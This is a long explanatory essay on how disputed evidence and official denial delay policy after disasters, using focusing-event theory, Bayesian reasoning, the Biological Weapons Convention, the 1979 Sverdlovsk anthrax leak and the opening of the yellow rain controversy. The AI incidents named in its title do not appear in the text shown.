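# Disputed evidence and official denial after disasters: Sverdlovsk, yellow rain and AI incidents

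## Why the facts of a disaster matter for policy

Governments often change their laws after a disaster, but first the people with the power to act usually have to agree on what happened and what caused it. Two disputes from the last decades of the Cold War show how they can fail to agree. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States correctly suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials denied it for more than a decade. In 1981 the United States confidently accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying poisons, soon known as yellow rain, on people in Southeast Asia, but the evidence was later discredited. Both charges fell under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided no way to investigate them on site. Failures of AI systems have since led to similar disputes.

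### Focusing events and the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that statistics alone often fail to get a problem onto the government's agenda, so something else has to give it a push. That push could come from a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience.

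In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that researchers could measure it. He defined it as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a given disaster will draw. The timing condition matters most for disputed disasters, because a government that hides an accident keeps the public from learning of it when policymakers do, whatever the death toll.

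Kingdon explains what happens next with three "streams" that run more or less independently: the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals specialists have ready, and the politics of the moment, including the national mood and the balance of parties. A policy window is the period in which someone can join all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call this opportunity "often fleeting" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. According to a summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window closes when the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Public interest generally fades within a month of a mass shooting in the United States, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* notes, while legislation takes far longer.

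A disaster can lead to major policy change, as when the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But the opportunity is short, and everyone involved knows it. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) points out that groups that want change have to hurry, while their opponents need only delay until the alarm fades and people start to count the costs of acting. An official denial can create the same delay. The party that issues it doesn't have to persuade anyone that its story is true, as long as the dispute lasts until the opportunity has passed. It therefore makes sense to measure the time to agreed facts, meaning the interval between an event and the point at which those who would have to act accept the same account of it.

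Visible harm leaves less to argue about after a disaster. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that the politics afterwards varied considerably with the type of event and how the interested groups were organised. Events whose harms are subtle or open to dispute are less likely to focus attention on a single problem. His comparison of the Exxon Valdez spill with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant suggests why. The spill covered birds, sea mammals and beaches in oil, in a place Americans thought of as pristine. Oil company representatives appeared before Congress less often than they had before the spill, and when they did appear, they talked about oil spills in general. Three Mile Island did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The nuclear industry came forward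 readily and presented the accident as a success, since the plant's layers of safety equipment had contained it. Birkland also attributes the difference to nuclear policy having already become polarised by then, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visible harm.

However, policymakers often act without waiting for agreed facts. Birkland's early work implied that a focusing event makes the causes of a problem clearer. In the 2019 paper, a conference draft, he calls that picture "mechanistic" and argues that more attention can bring more ambiguity, because every group arrives with its own account of the "real" cause. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, much of which conservatives had wanted for years, well before the official commission on the attacks had begun work. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games,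 lax parents and much else, and Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, largely because it could legislate about those things. Birkland even suggests that some ambiguity helps, since it leaves room for compromise.

In all of these cases, though, a legislature acted at home and didn't need the consent of anyone it blamed. Agreed facts matter more when the remedy depends on the accused, as it does in arms control. Other states can't inspect a laboratory or close a weapons programme unless the accused government cooperates or comes under heavy pressure, and a government that denies the event has no reason to help fix it.

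### Slow disasters and tired publics

Birkland's definition fits earthquakes and plane crashes. It fits less well when harm builds up over months or when the public learns of it piece by piece, as tends to happen with disputed events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, tested the definition on COVID-19. The pandemic was harmful and relatively rare, but it didn't meet most of the definition's criteria. It wasn't sudden in the way an earthquake is, it had no geographical boundary, and US health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public did.

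COVID-19 dominated the policy agenda. One study compared case numbers for six outbreaks with quarterly mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had the largest estimated effect on mentions in both, though that estimate rests on only nine months of data. Congress enacted eleven COVID-related laws between March and the third quarter of 2020. Nearly all paid for relief, testing or treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent the next pandemic.

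DeLeo and colleagues conclude that sudden events and slowly worsening statistics lie on a continuum. They sort crises by how fast the signs of harm accumulate and how long the effects last. A fast, short crisis, such as the SARS outbreak of 2003, draws attention but fades before governments learn much. A fast, long one can open several windows for policy change. When signs accumulate over years, as with avian influenza, officials at least have time to prepare. DeLeo and colleagues also cite Kristin O'Donovan's finding that single events tend not to open windows at all, and that change comes with accumulated experience of the same problem.

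New evidence in a long dispute over a disaster might give policymakers more than one chance to act, but only if people are still paying attention when it arrives. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will be. The study used Google search data to track public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year, six from before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower for the later two groups. The paper attributes the drop to political polarisation and the flood of information and misinformation that came with COVID-19. That explanation is closer to a conjecture, since search counts can't show why people searched less. The study covers only sudden events, so it doesn't directly apply to slow ones.

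Attention to a disaster may not be enough to produce action. In *Defocusing Disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built a model of climate policy in which a disaster makes the risk more vivid, which raises the perceived return on cutting emissions, but also destroys output and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. The government can end up more worried but less able to pay for prevention. This result is theoretical and concerns climate shocks, but it gives a reason to question the assumption that agreed facts lead to action.

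### What a dispute can be about

People who argue over a disaster are often arguing about different questions. They may disagree about whether it happened, what caused it, or whether someone broke a rule. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open, as three American cases show.

Nobody doubted that TWA flight 800 had exploded off New York in 1996, but that did not establish whether the cause was a crime or a design fault. The crash resembled the bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie a few years before, and many people suspected terrorists. Investigators eventually traced the explosion to fuel vapour that had ignited in a nearly empty tank.

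At Three Mile Island, both the event and its physical cause were clear enough. The reactor lost coolant and some of its fuel melted. People still disagreed about whether this was a failure that someone should answer for or proof that the safety systems worked.

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores in the United States. This was plainly a deliberate crime, but at first it was not at all clear who had sent the letters, or whether they had any connection to the September 11 attacks beyond the timing.

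Attribution here means a finding about cause and responsibility, which presupposes that the event happened. Accusers tend to combine these questions. A government that announces "they used a banned weapon" is making claims about an event, its cause and the law, and evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others. An accused government can also separate the questions, conceding that people died and disputing only the cause, which does it much less harm than denying the deaths.

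### How much a piece of evidence should count

Probability theory has a simple way to express what evidence does to a disputed claim. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if explanation A is true) ÷ P(evidence if explanation B is true)

It enters into Bayes' rule, here written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

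The prior odds are the odds of A against B before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards.

Suppose an airliner explodes in mid-air. (The numbers here are invented.) Before anyone examines the wreckage, an investigator puts the odds of a bomb against a mechanical fault at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The laboratory then finds a kind of pitting in the metal that occurs in 60% of bombings and 3% of mechanical explosions. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.03 = 20, so the posterior odds are ¼ × 20 = 5, or 5 to 1 in favour of a bomb, a probability of about 83%. If the laboratory had looked and found no pitting, the ratio would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.97, about 0.41, and the probability of a bomb would have fallen to about 9%. Witness reports of a loud bang would hardly change the odds, since either cause would produce one.

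Evidence can be vivid, plentiful and entirely consistent with an accusation, yet do little to support it if it fits the rival explanation about as well.

The formula also shows how honest people can keep disagreeing. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 for a bomb would reach only 1 to 5, or about 17%, after seeing the same pitting. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would bring the two observers to about 99% and 80%, close enough for most decisions, but only if it were independent of the first, which a second test on the same contaminated sample would not be.

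They may also disagree about the ratio itself. Suppose a critic shows that ordinary fuel explosions leave the same pitting in 30% of cases rather than 3%. The ratio drops from 20 to 2, and an investigator who had put the odds of a bomb at 5 to 1 should lower them to 1 to 2. The laboratory was right about the pitting, but the estimate of how often it occurs without a bomb was too low, and accusers have little incentive to check that estimate.

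### What the Biological Weapons Convention provides

The rule at issue over both Sverdlovsk and yellow rain came from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The BWC extended the ban on using such weapons, set by the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to possessing them.

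Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), commits each party "never in any circumstance to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, including disease prevention. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article II required parties to destroy any of these they held, or divert them to peaceful uses, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force.

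The Biological Weapons Convention has to allow work for peaceful purposes, since nobody can develop an anthrax vaccine without anthrax. But this makes the ban depend on purpose and quantity, which are hard for outsiders to see. A country would keep a culture of anthrax in a military laboratory whether it was working on a vaccine or a weapon, so finding one does little to show which. Tonnes of dried spores would point to a weapon, but someone would have to get inside the facility to find them.

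The treaty provides no inspectors to do that. In January 1976 the heads of all US federal departments and agencies certified to the President that they were in full compliance, and other countries had to decide whether to believe them. A party that suspects a violation can invoke Article V, which commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The complaint should include all possible evidence, which the accused state may well be withholding. The parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but each of the five permanent members can veto one, as the Soviet Union and the United States both could.

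States can still use the complaint procedure to make accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity and took its case to the Security Council, which rejected it, according to an Arms Control Association article reposted on Longterm Wiki. The episode helped bring the treaty's members back to talks about verification. That year they set up a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). The group has scheduled its tenth session for 7–11 December 2026 and is due to report its findings to a review conference in 2027 (CBW Events, 2026). In August 2026 it still had much to do to finish by December, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

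## Sverdlovsk: how the cause was denied and then established

On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, an army base with a microbiology laboratory on the southern side of Sverdlovsk. People in the south of the city began to die of anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for four years. Sverdlovsk, now called Ekaterinburg, had 1.2 million inhabitants and lay 1,400 km east of Moscow, in a military area closed to foreigners. Nobody could show convincingly that the spores had come from the base until 1993 and 1994, and Russian military officials continued to dispute it afterwards.

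### The outbreak and the official explanation

Anthrax is mainly a disease of sheep and cattle. People usually catch it through the skin when they handle infected animals or hides. More rarely, they get it by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores, which causes inhalational anthrax. The dispute over Sverdlovsk centered on whether the victims had eaten the bacteria or inhaled them.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) is the fullest account of the outbreak. The researchers went to the city after the Soviet Union had collapsed and gathered details of 77 patients, 66 of whom died. The first fell ill on 4 April and the last on 15 May. Most were men, with an average age of 42. The patients had fevers, coughed and struggled to breathe, and those who died did so about three days after their first symptoms.

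Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April. The next day the city began sending most suspected cases to Hospital No. 40, which set aside separate areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Burial teams put the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime and kept them to one part of a cemetery. Medical teams went from house to house handing out antibiotics and disinfecting kitchens. In the worst-hit district, fire brigades washed down buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and road crews paved several dirt streets with asphalt. Clinics there vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Officials used posters and newspaper articles to warn residents about uninspected meat, and at highway checkpoints they seized and burned meat coming in from the south.

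Local medical officials later told Meselson's team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. In 1980, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published the official explanation that livestock south of the city had caught anthrax and that people had fallen ill after eating the meat or handling the animals.

### How the news reached the West

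The first press reports came from *Possev*, a magazine that an anti-Soviet émigré group published in Frankfurt. Medvedev (1980), a Soviet-born biochemist working in London, traced how its stories spread. In October 1979 *Possev* ran a short unsigned item saying that a bacteriological accident had killed several thousand people in Novosibirsk, a different city. The British magazine *Now!* turned this into a cover story and named two scientists who supposedly ran the secret institute there. Medvedev knew that neither man ran it; both worked in ordinary research institutes and often travelled abroad.

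In January 1980 *Possev* printed a second story, this time about Sverdlovsk. It described an explosion at "military settlement 19", a cloud of anthrax that the north wind carried over the village of Kashino, and 30 to 40 deaths a day for a month. The West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* reprinted the story in February. The story was right about the compound, the north wind and Kashino. But its daily toll implied about 1,000 deaths, roughly fifteen times the number investigators could later confirm. People from the Soviet weapons programme have since described a missing filter rather than an explosion.

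After the US government asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet news agency Tass acknowledged an anthrax epidemic, so the dispute was only over its cause. Tass blamed weather that had left livestock prone to disease, poor hygiene, and meat from unauthorised sellers.

False details in the early reports helped the Soviet denial. Medvedev argued in *New Scientist* that July that pulmonary anthrax was thought to kill within two or three days, so a single cloud of spores couldn't have gone on killing 30 to 40 people a day for a month. He didn't endorse the official explanation of contaminated meat, and he thought a laboratory accident possible, but he saw no evidence of a weapon. M. M. Kaplan of Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament group, sent the article to the head of the Soviet delegation at the Committee on Disarmament and wrote that it cast further doubt on the American allegations.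 Medvedev's reasoning was valid, but both of his premises were wrong. The daily toll was a rumour, and people can fall ill with anthrax much longer after inhaling the spores than doctors then believed.

### The American assessment of March 1980

US intelligence also started from émigré rumours. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA heard in October 1979 of an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk that had killed 40 to 60 people, but judged the evidence insufficient. As more reports appeared, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found possible signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov.

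In March 1980 a committee of the US intelligence agencies wrote a formal judgement, now public as the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee concluded that an outbreak of disease, "probably pulmonary anthrax", had followed an accident at the military facility. From the nature of the accident and the number of victims, it inferred that the facility had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose would require. It had considered other explanations, including a badly run vaccine test, and found none adequate. It therefore saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological warfare programme. The State Department agreed that the accident was evidence of biological warfare stocks, but dissented on the active programme because it thought there was too little evidence that the facility was currently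 producing weapons.

The committee was right about the place and the disease, but two of its arguments were weak. The first was that Soviet officials had kept silent, although they usually announced natural epidemics. But officials in Sverdlovsk had put up posters, and Medvedev knew of three articles about anthrax in a local newspaper in April 1979. The second argument, about quantity, was weaker still because it relied on a death toll that nobody knew. American estimates of the toll became less accurate with time. The toll rumoured in October 1979 was close to the truth, but by the autumn of 1980 an Air Force summary gave a range of 200 to 2,000.

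These errors persisted in 1986, when the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in a public booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, that a pressurised system had probably exploded and released as much as 10 kg of dry spores. The agency cited reports of hundreds of deaths within ten days and perhaps 1,000 or more cases. It also argued, more convincingly, that spraying disinfectant around a military base was a strange response to bad meat. But it claimed that the army had taken total control within two weeks, whereas Meselson and colleagues later found that military personnel had taken little or no part in the medical response.

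The length of the outbreak was a problem for the American account too. People had gone on dying for weeks, which was too long for one passing cloud, according to the textbooks. CIA and DIA analysts therefore assumed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later victims had eaten meat from cattle the spores had contaminated. This meant that the American account also attributed some deaths to bad meat.

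### Why the meat story persuaded outsiders

The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He recalled his doubts in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019). Textbooks gave an incubation period of about four to seven days, yet classified sources reported deaths over six weeks. The CIA's working group still called airborne infection "probable", the middle of its three confidence levels. Meselson wanted to go to Sverdlovsk and investigate. He also doubted the sources, since most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had noticed nothing extraordinary.

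Soviet officials refused his requests to visit the city, but in 1986 they let him come to Moscow to talk to four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak. According to a cable in the National Security Archive's collection, he told US officials that September that he doubted the thoroughness of the 1980 American study. He didn't find the Soviet explanation satisfactory either, though he thought the story "seemed to hang together" and wanted to check it. The State Department commented that he had failed to pursue the tough questions.

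In April 1988 two of the physicians presented their case in the United States. They said infected animals and meat had caused 96 human cases between 4 April and 18 May. Of these, 79 were gastrointestinal, 64 of them fatal, and 17 were skin infections, none of them fatal. They showed examples of autopsy data. The Soviet account attributed the large number of male victims to the head of the household getting the largest portion of meat, and to drinking, which had left many men with ulcers or gastritis. Meselson called the explanation "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

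A careful scientist might have found the tainted-meat explanation plausible for several reasons. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and Soviet vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The visiting physicians had seen the patients, while most of the CIA's sources had not. Bad meat could stay on sale or in people's kitchens for weeks, while a cloud would be gone in hours. Meselson had also found serious faults in the US government's other charge, about yellow rain.

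The six-week outbreak seemed to strongly favour the meat explanation because an outbreak that long seemed almost impossible after an airborne release. But that judgement relied on the standard human incubation period of 2 to 6 days, which was based on very limited data. Experiments on other primates, published in the 1950s and 1960s, had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks and that some animals fell ill only after about 90 days. Given those results, the length of the outbreak did little to distinguish between the two explanations.

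The proportion of intestinal cases in the Soviet figures was also suspicious. According to the DIA's booklet, about 95% of human anthrax cases in the Soviet Union affected the skin and 2.4% the gut, or roughly 40 skin cases for every intestinal one. The physicians, however, described nearly five intestinal cases for every skin case. If many people had handled contaminated carcasses, one would expect more skin infections than that. The discrepancy was a good reason to ask for the tissue, though it didn't establish inhalation anthrax, which was rarer still.

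CIA analysts rejected the physicians' account in a May 1988 report subtitled "The Deception Continues". Meselson's critics thought he had lent his authority to a false story, and Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg made that charge in their 1999 book *Plague Wars*. Wade (1994), in a generally admiring *New York Times* profile titled *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, called the Soviet assurances "a cunning web of falsehoods" and credited Meselson with later reversing his view.

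Meselson and his co-authors gave a more cautious account of 1988 in their 1994 paper. Those who had attended the meetings recalled thinking that the physicians had made a plausible case but needed to supply more evidence. In the 2019 podcast, Meselson described the refused visits and then the eventual trip without mentioning his endorsement of the Soviet explanation. He had good grounds for calling the American case unproven, but in 1989 he went further, relying on evidence that the accused government had selected.

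### Yeltsin's statement

In 1990 Russian newspapers began to print interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who questioned the meat story. Officials at Compound 19 replied that they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. Late in 1991 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, ordered an adviser to find out what had caused the epidemic. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the epidemic.

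The following May, Yeltsin told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". He said he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who telephoned Ustinov and told him to close the facilities. Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved the laboratories to another region instead. Asked why he had kept quiet, he said that nobody had asked him.

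Newspapers reported Yeltsin's admission in 1992, although some people have since claimed that it was only a translator's footnote in the English edition of his autobiography. *Komsomolskaya Pravda* carried the statement on 27 May, in an issue that Meselson (1993) cited in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported it that June, including the remarks about Andropov and Ustinov.

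Yeltsin's statement was weak evidence of the cause, and investigators still had to examine the physical evidence. He was repeating what the KGB had told him, he gave no details of the accident, and in 1992 he had political reasons to distance himself from the Soviet military. That September, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom he had put in charge of chemical and biological disarmament, publicly doubted that the infection had come from the base.

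### What the tissue showed

Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, with a team that included a pathologist, a veterinarian and his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the 1979 autopsies and still kept preserved organs and tissue from 42 victims. They had already concluded from this material that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, and had submitted papers to a Russian journal.

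Inhaled and foodborne anthrax differ in where the infection first does damage. Inhaled spores travel from the lungs to the lymph nodes in the chest, while swallowed bacteria should first affect the gut and the nodes that drain it. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) reported bleeding and dead tissue in the chest nodes in every case. Only 9 of the 42 had inflamed nodes around the gut.

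Defenders of the meat story could have pointed to the bleeding that pathologists saw in the lining of the stomach or intestines in 39 of the bodies. Abramova and colleagues attributed this to bacteria that had spread through the bloodstream, which had also caused bleeding around the brain in 21 cases. The overall pattern fitted inhalation far better than eating contaminated meat. But the pathologists acknowledged that nobody had published a comparable study of people known to have had intestinal anthrax, so they couldn't estimate how often eating contaminated meat would cause this kind of damage.

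### Where the victims were in the daytime

The tissue showed how the victims had caught anthrax but not where the spores came from. To find the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been, but the KGB had taken the records. A Russian law of April 1992 had promised better pensions to the victims' families, so the government compiled a list of the dead from KGB records, with 68 names and home addresses. A member of parliament gave the team a copy.

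Guillemin and two Russian colleagues then went door to door. For the 1994 paper, they interviewed relatives or friends of 43 people on the list, and nine survivors or their relatives. They asked where each patient had worked, and whether by day or night. The team checked the names against gravestones, hospital lists and autopsy notes. They removed three people whose preserved tissue didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which brought the total to 66 deaths.

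Home addresses showed no clear pattern, except that most were in the southern part of the city. So the team mapped people by where they had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. They put day workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. They had home and daytime addresses for 66 patients, dead and surviving. For 57 of them, the daytime address was in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Another three worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck. Eighteen patients worked at one ceramics factory, ten of them in a pipe shop with about 450 daytime workers.

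The date of exposure was worked out from the cases of five men who lived and worked in other parts of the city. All five had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, the base next to Compound 19, and one family still had diary notes showing that the course began at 8.30 on Monday 2 April. The men went home each evening, so if they caught anthrax at the base, it must have been during the day that week.

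The team then looked at weather records from the city's airport, obtained from an archive in Colorado. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction.

Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages outside the city. All six lay along the same line, and the farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19. A veterinary report recorded that seven sheep and a cow had died there, beginning on 5 April. The earliest documented animal case came a day after the first human one, which undermined one of the strongest points for the Soviet account, that the animals had died first. The team found mentions of a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another dead on 3 April,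 but no record of an anthrax diagnosis for either. Villagers in Abramovo also said that no person there had caught anthrax, which is odd if infected meat had come from the villages.

### How unlikely was the cluster if meat was to blame?

About 22,000 people, under 2% of Sverdlovsk's population, lived in the two military compounds and the exposed area between them and the ceramics factory. If contaminated meat had reached buyers evenly across the city, we would expect about one of the 66 mapped patients there.

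That is unfair to the meat story, since the seller might have traded only in the southern district. So assume, with an invented figure that favours the story, that half of the people who ate the meat spent their days inside the strip. Count only the 57 patients whom the team's daytime rule had placed there. If each patient is like a separate toss of a coin, the probability of finding at least 57 of 66 inside is

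P = [C(66,57) + C(66,58) + … + C(66,66)] ÷ 2⁶⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1 in 1.7 billion. (C(66,57) is the number of ways to pick 57 patients out of 66.)

The cases aren't independent, though, because families share a joint of meat and workmates share a canteen. If the 66 cases went back to only 20 independent purchases, 17 of them by people in the strip (about the same proportion), the probability rises to about 1 in 780. Assuming independence had made it about two million times smaller, which is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities in arguments of this kind.

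Even a probability of 1 in 780 is strong evidence for an airborne release. If a release would produce a cluster at least this tight half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ (1/780) = 390. Someone who had put the odds of a release at 1 to 10 should then move to 39 to 1, a probability of more than 97%.

The calculation has two other weaknesses. The team drew the strip after seeing where the cases were, which makes any cluster look more impressive. And a single delivery of bad meat to the ceramics factory's canteen could explain 18 of the patients. But it couldn't explain the reservists, the pensioners at home or the sheep. The airport's weather observers had also recorded the wind without knowing where anyone would fall ill. The agreement between these separate sources rules out contaminated meat for practical purposes.

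Sceptics in Moscow had objected that a leak should have caused many more cases right beside Compound 19. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. Between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, the dose along the plume's centre falls by a factor of 40. But the plume widens as it travels, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4. One would therefore expect a long trail of cases.

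### Later denials and the genome

The 1994 paper didn't end official denial. In 1998 a newspaper asked Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, whether he still claimed that no biological munitions had exploded at the base and no mass deaths had occurred there. He said that professionals laughed at such stories. He could dismiss the old rumour of an explosion without addressing a leak. He suggested that spores might have escaped through the chimney of a brick factory that had burned infected cows. He also said that he had run a computer analysis of three explanations, and that sabotage meant to discredit the institute had scored highest.

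Some of his claims were already known to be false. He said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19. He also argued that a single release would have killed everyone within two or three days, which repeated the old error about incubation.

Yevstigneyev also said that foreign experts had found four different strains of anthrax in the victims, which would be odd after a single accident. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, later tested part of this claim by sequencing DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. Only 1.2% of the data came from the bacterium, but this covered 99% of a reference genome. They found no sign of mixed strains. An earlier test of the same two specimens had also found none, so the result doesn't rule out a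 mixture in other victims.

The strain was ordinary and closely related to two that laboratories in Asia had used for vaccines. Sahl and colleagues found no trace of genetic engineering and no mutations for drug resistance. These findings don't show whether people at the compound were working on vaccines or weapons.

### What is still unknown

The number of dead remains uncertain because the records are gone. The 66 confirmed deaths are a minimum. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105, and *The sepsis model* cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths. Meselson and colleagues thought the government's list might include most or all of the dead. They couldn't explain why none of the patients was younger than 24.

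How the leak happened is known only from testimony. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat who moved to the United States, told Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. No official investigation has published a finding confirming this.

Estimates of how much escaped differ enormously. The DIA put the dose that kills half of those exposed at 8,000 to 10,000 spores. But people vary in how susceptible they are, and in a large group a few will die from far less. Meselson and colleagues took the amount of variation from an experiment on 1,236 monkeys and worked out the dose that would kill 2% of people, about the share who died in the pipe shop:

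8,000 × 10^(−2.05 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9 spores

Here −2.05 is the point on a normal curve with 2% of the population below it, and 0.7 is the slope, or how quickly deaths rise with dose. Under the plume model, about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams, had to be released for each worker almost 3 km downwind to inhale nine. Different assumptions raised the estimate to nearly a gram. The DIA's figure of 10 kg is at least 10,000 times higher. William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. US analysts continued to believe that pounds of spores had escaped.

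The quantity mattered because a gram could have come from research that the Biological Weapons Convention permits. Wade asked why, in that case, the Soviet government had gone to such lengths to lie about it. A small leak also doesn't show that the laboratory held little anthrax, since a faulty filter might release a gram from a plant that made tonnes. Alibek said that Compound 19 did produce it on an industrial scale. If he was right, the committee of March 1980 was correct about the weapons programme, although it had relied partly on an inflated estimate of the deaths. In *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, a Moscow Times report on the 1994 paper, an American diplomat said that the question of a treaty violation was still open. The team had established that the spores came from Compound 19, but could not interview anyone who lived there. According to Frontline, Russia never let Western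 inspectors into the facility.

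## Yellow rain: how the evidence was assembled and came apart

The United States had good reason to suspect a leak at Sverdlovsk, even though some of its arguments were weak. Eighteen months after that assessment, it made a second charge, that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. It had far more evidence this time, including hundreds of interviews, laboratory reports and samples of the supposed poison, but most of it was later discredited. The samples were the droppings of wild honeybees, and government laboratories in four countries couldn't find the toxins Washington had named. Some researchers have continued to argue that someone used some kind of chemical weapon, which is harder to rule out.

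### From refugee reports to an accusation

The first reports came from the Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos and neighbouring countries. From 1960 the CIA secretly recruited and supplied a mostly Hmong army to fight the Lao and Vietnamese communists. After the communists won in 1975, some Hmong fought on around Phu Bia, the highest mountain in Laos, and tens of thousands fled to camps in Thailand. Refugees in the camps told relief workers that aircraft were dropping poison on their villages. Cambodian fighters made similar claims after Vietnam invaded their country at the end of 1978, and so did Afghan fighters after the Soviet invasion a year later.

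*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) summarised the Hmong accounts. The refugees described smoke, powder and liquid in many colours, but about 70% described an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain when it hit the roofs. They said it left sticky yellow spots on leaves and rocks, burned the skin and caused vomiting, often with blood. Some victims reportedly died within hours and others after weeks. The refugees also reported dead animals and withered crops.

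The US embassy in Bangkok passed on such accounts in September 1978 but warned that they should be treated as raw information. The Carter administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, which all rejected the charge. But American experts couldn't identify the poison. The symptoms fitted no known chemical weapon, and tests for the standard ones were negative.

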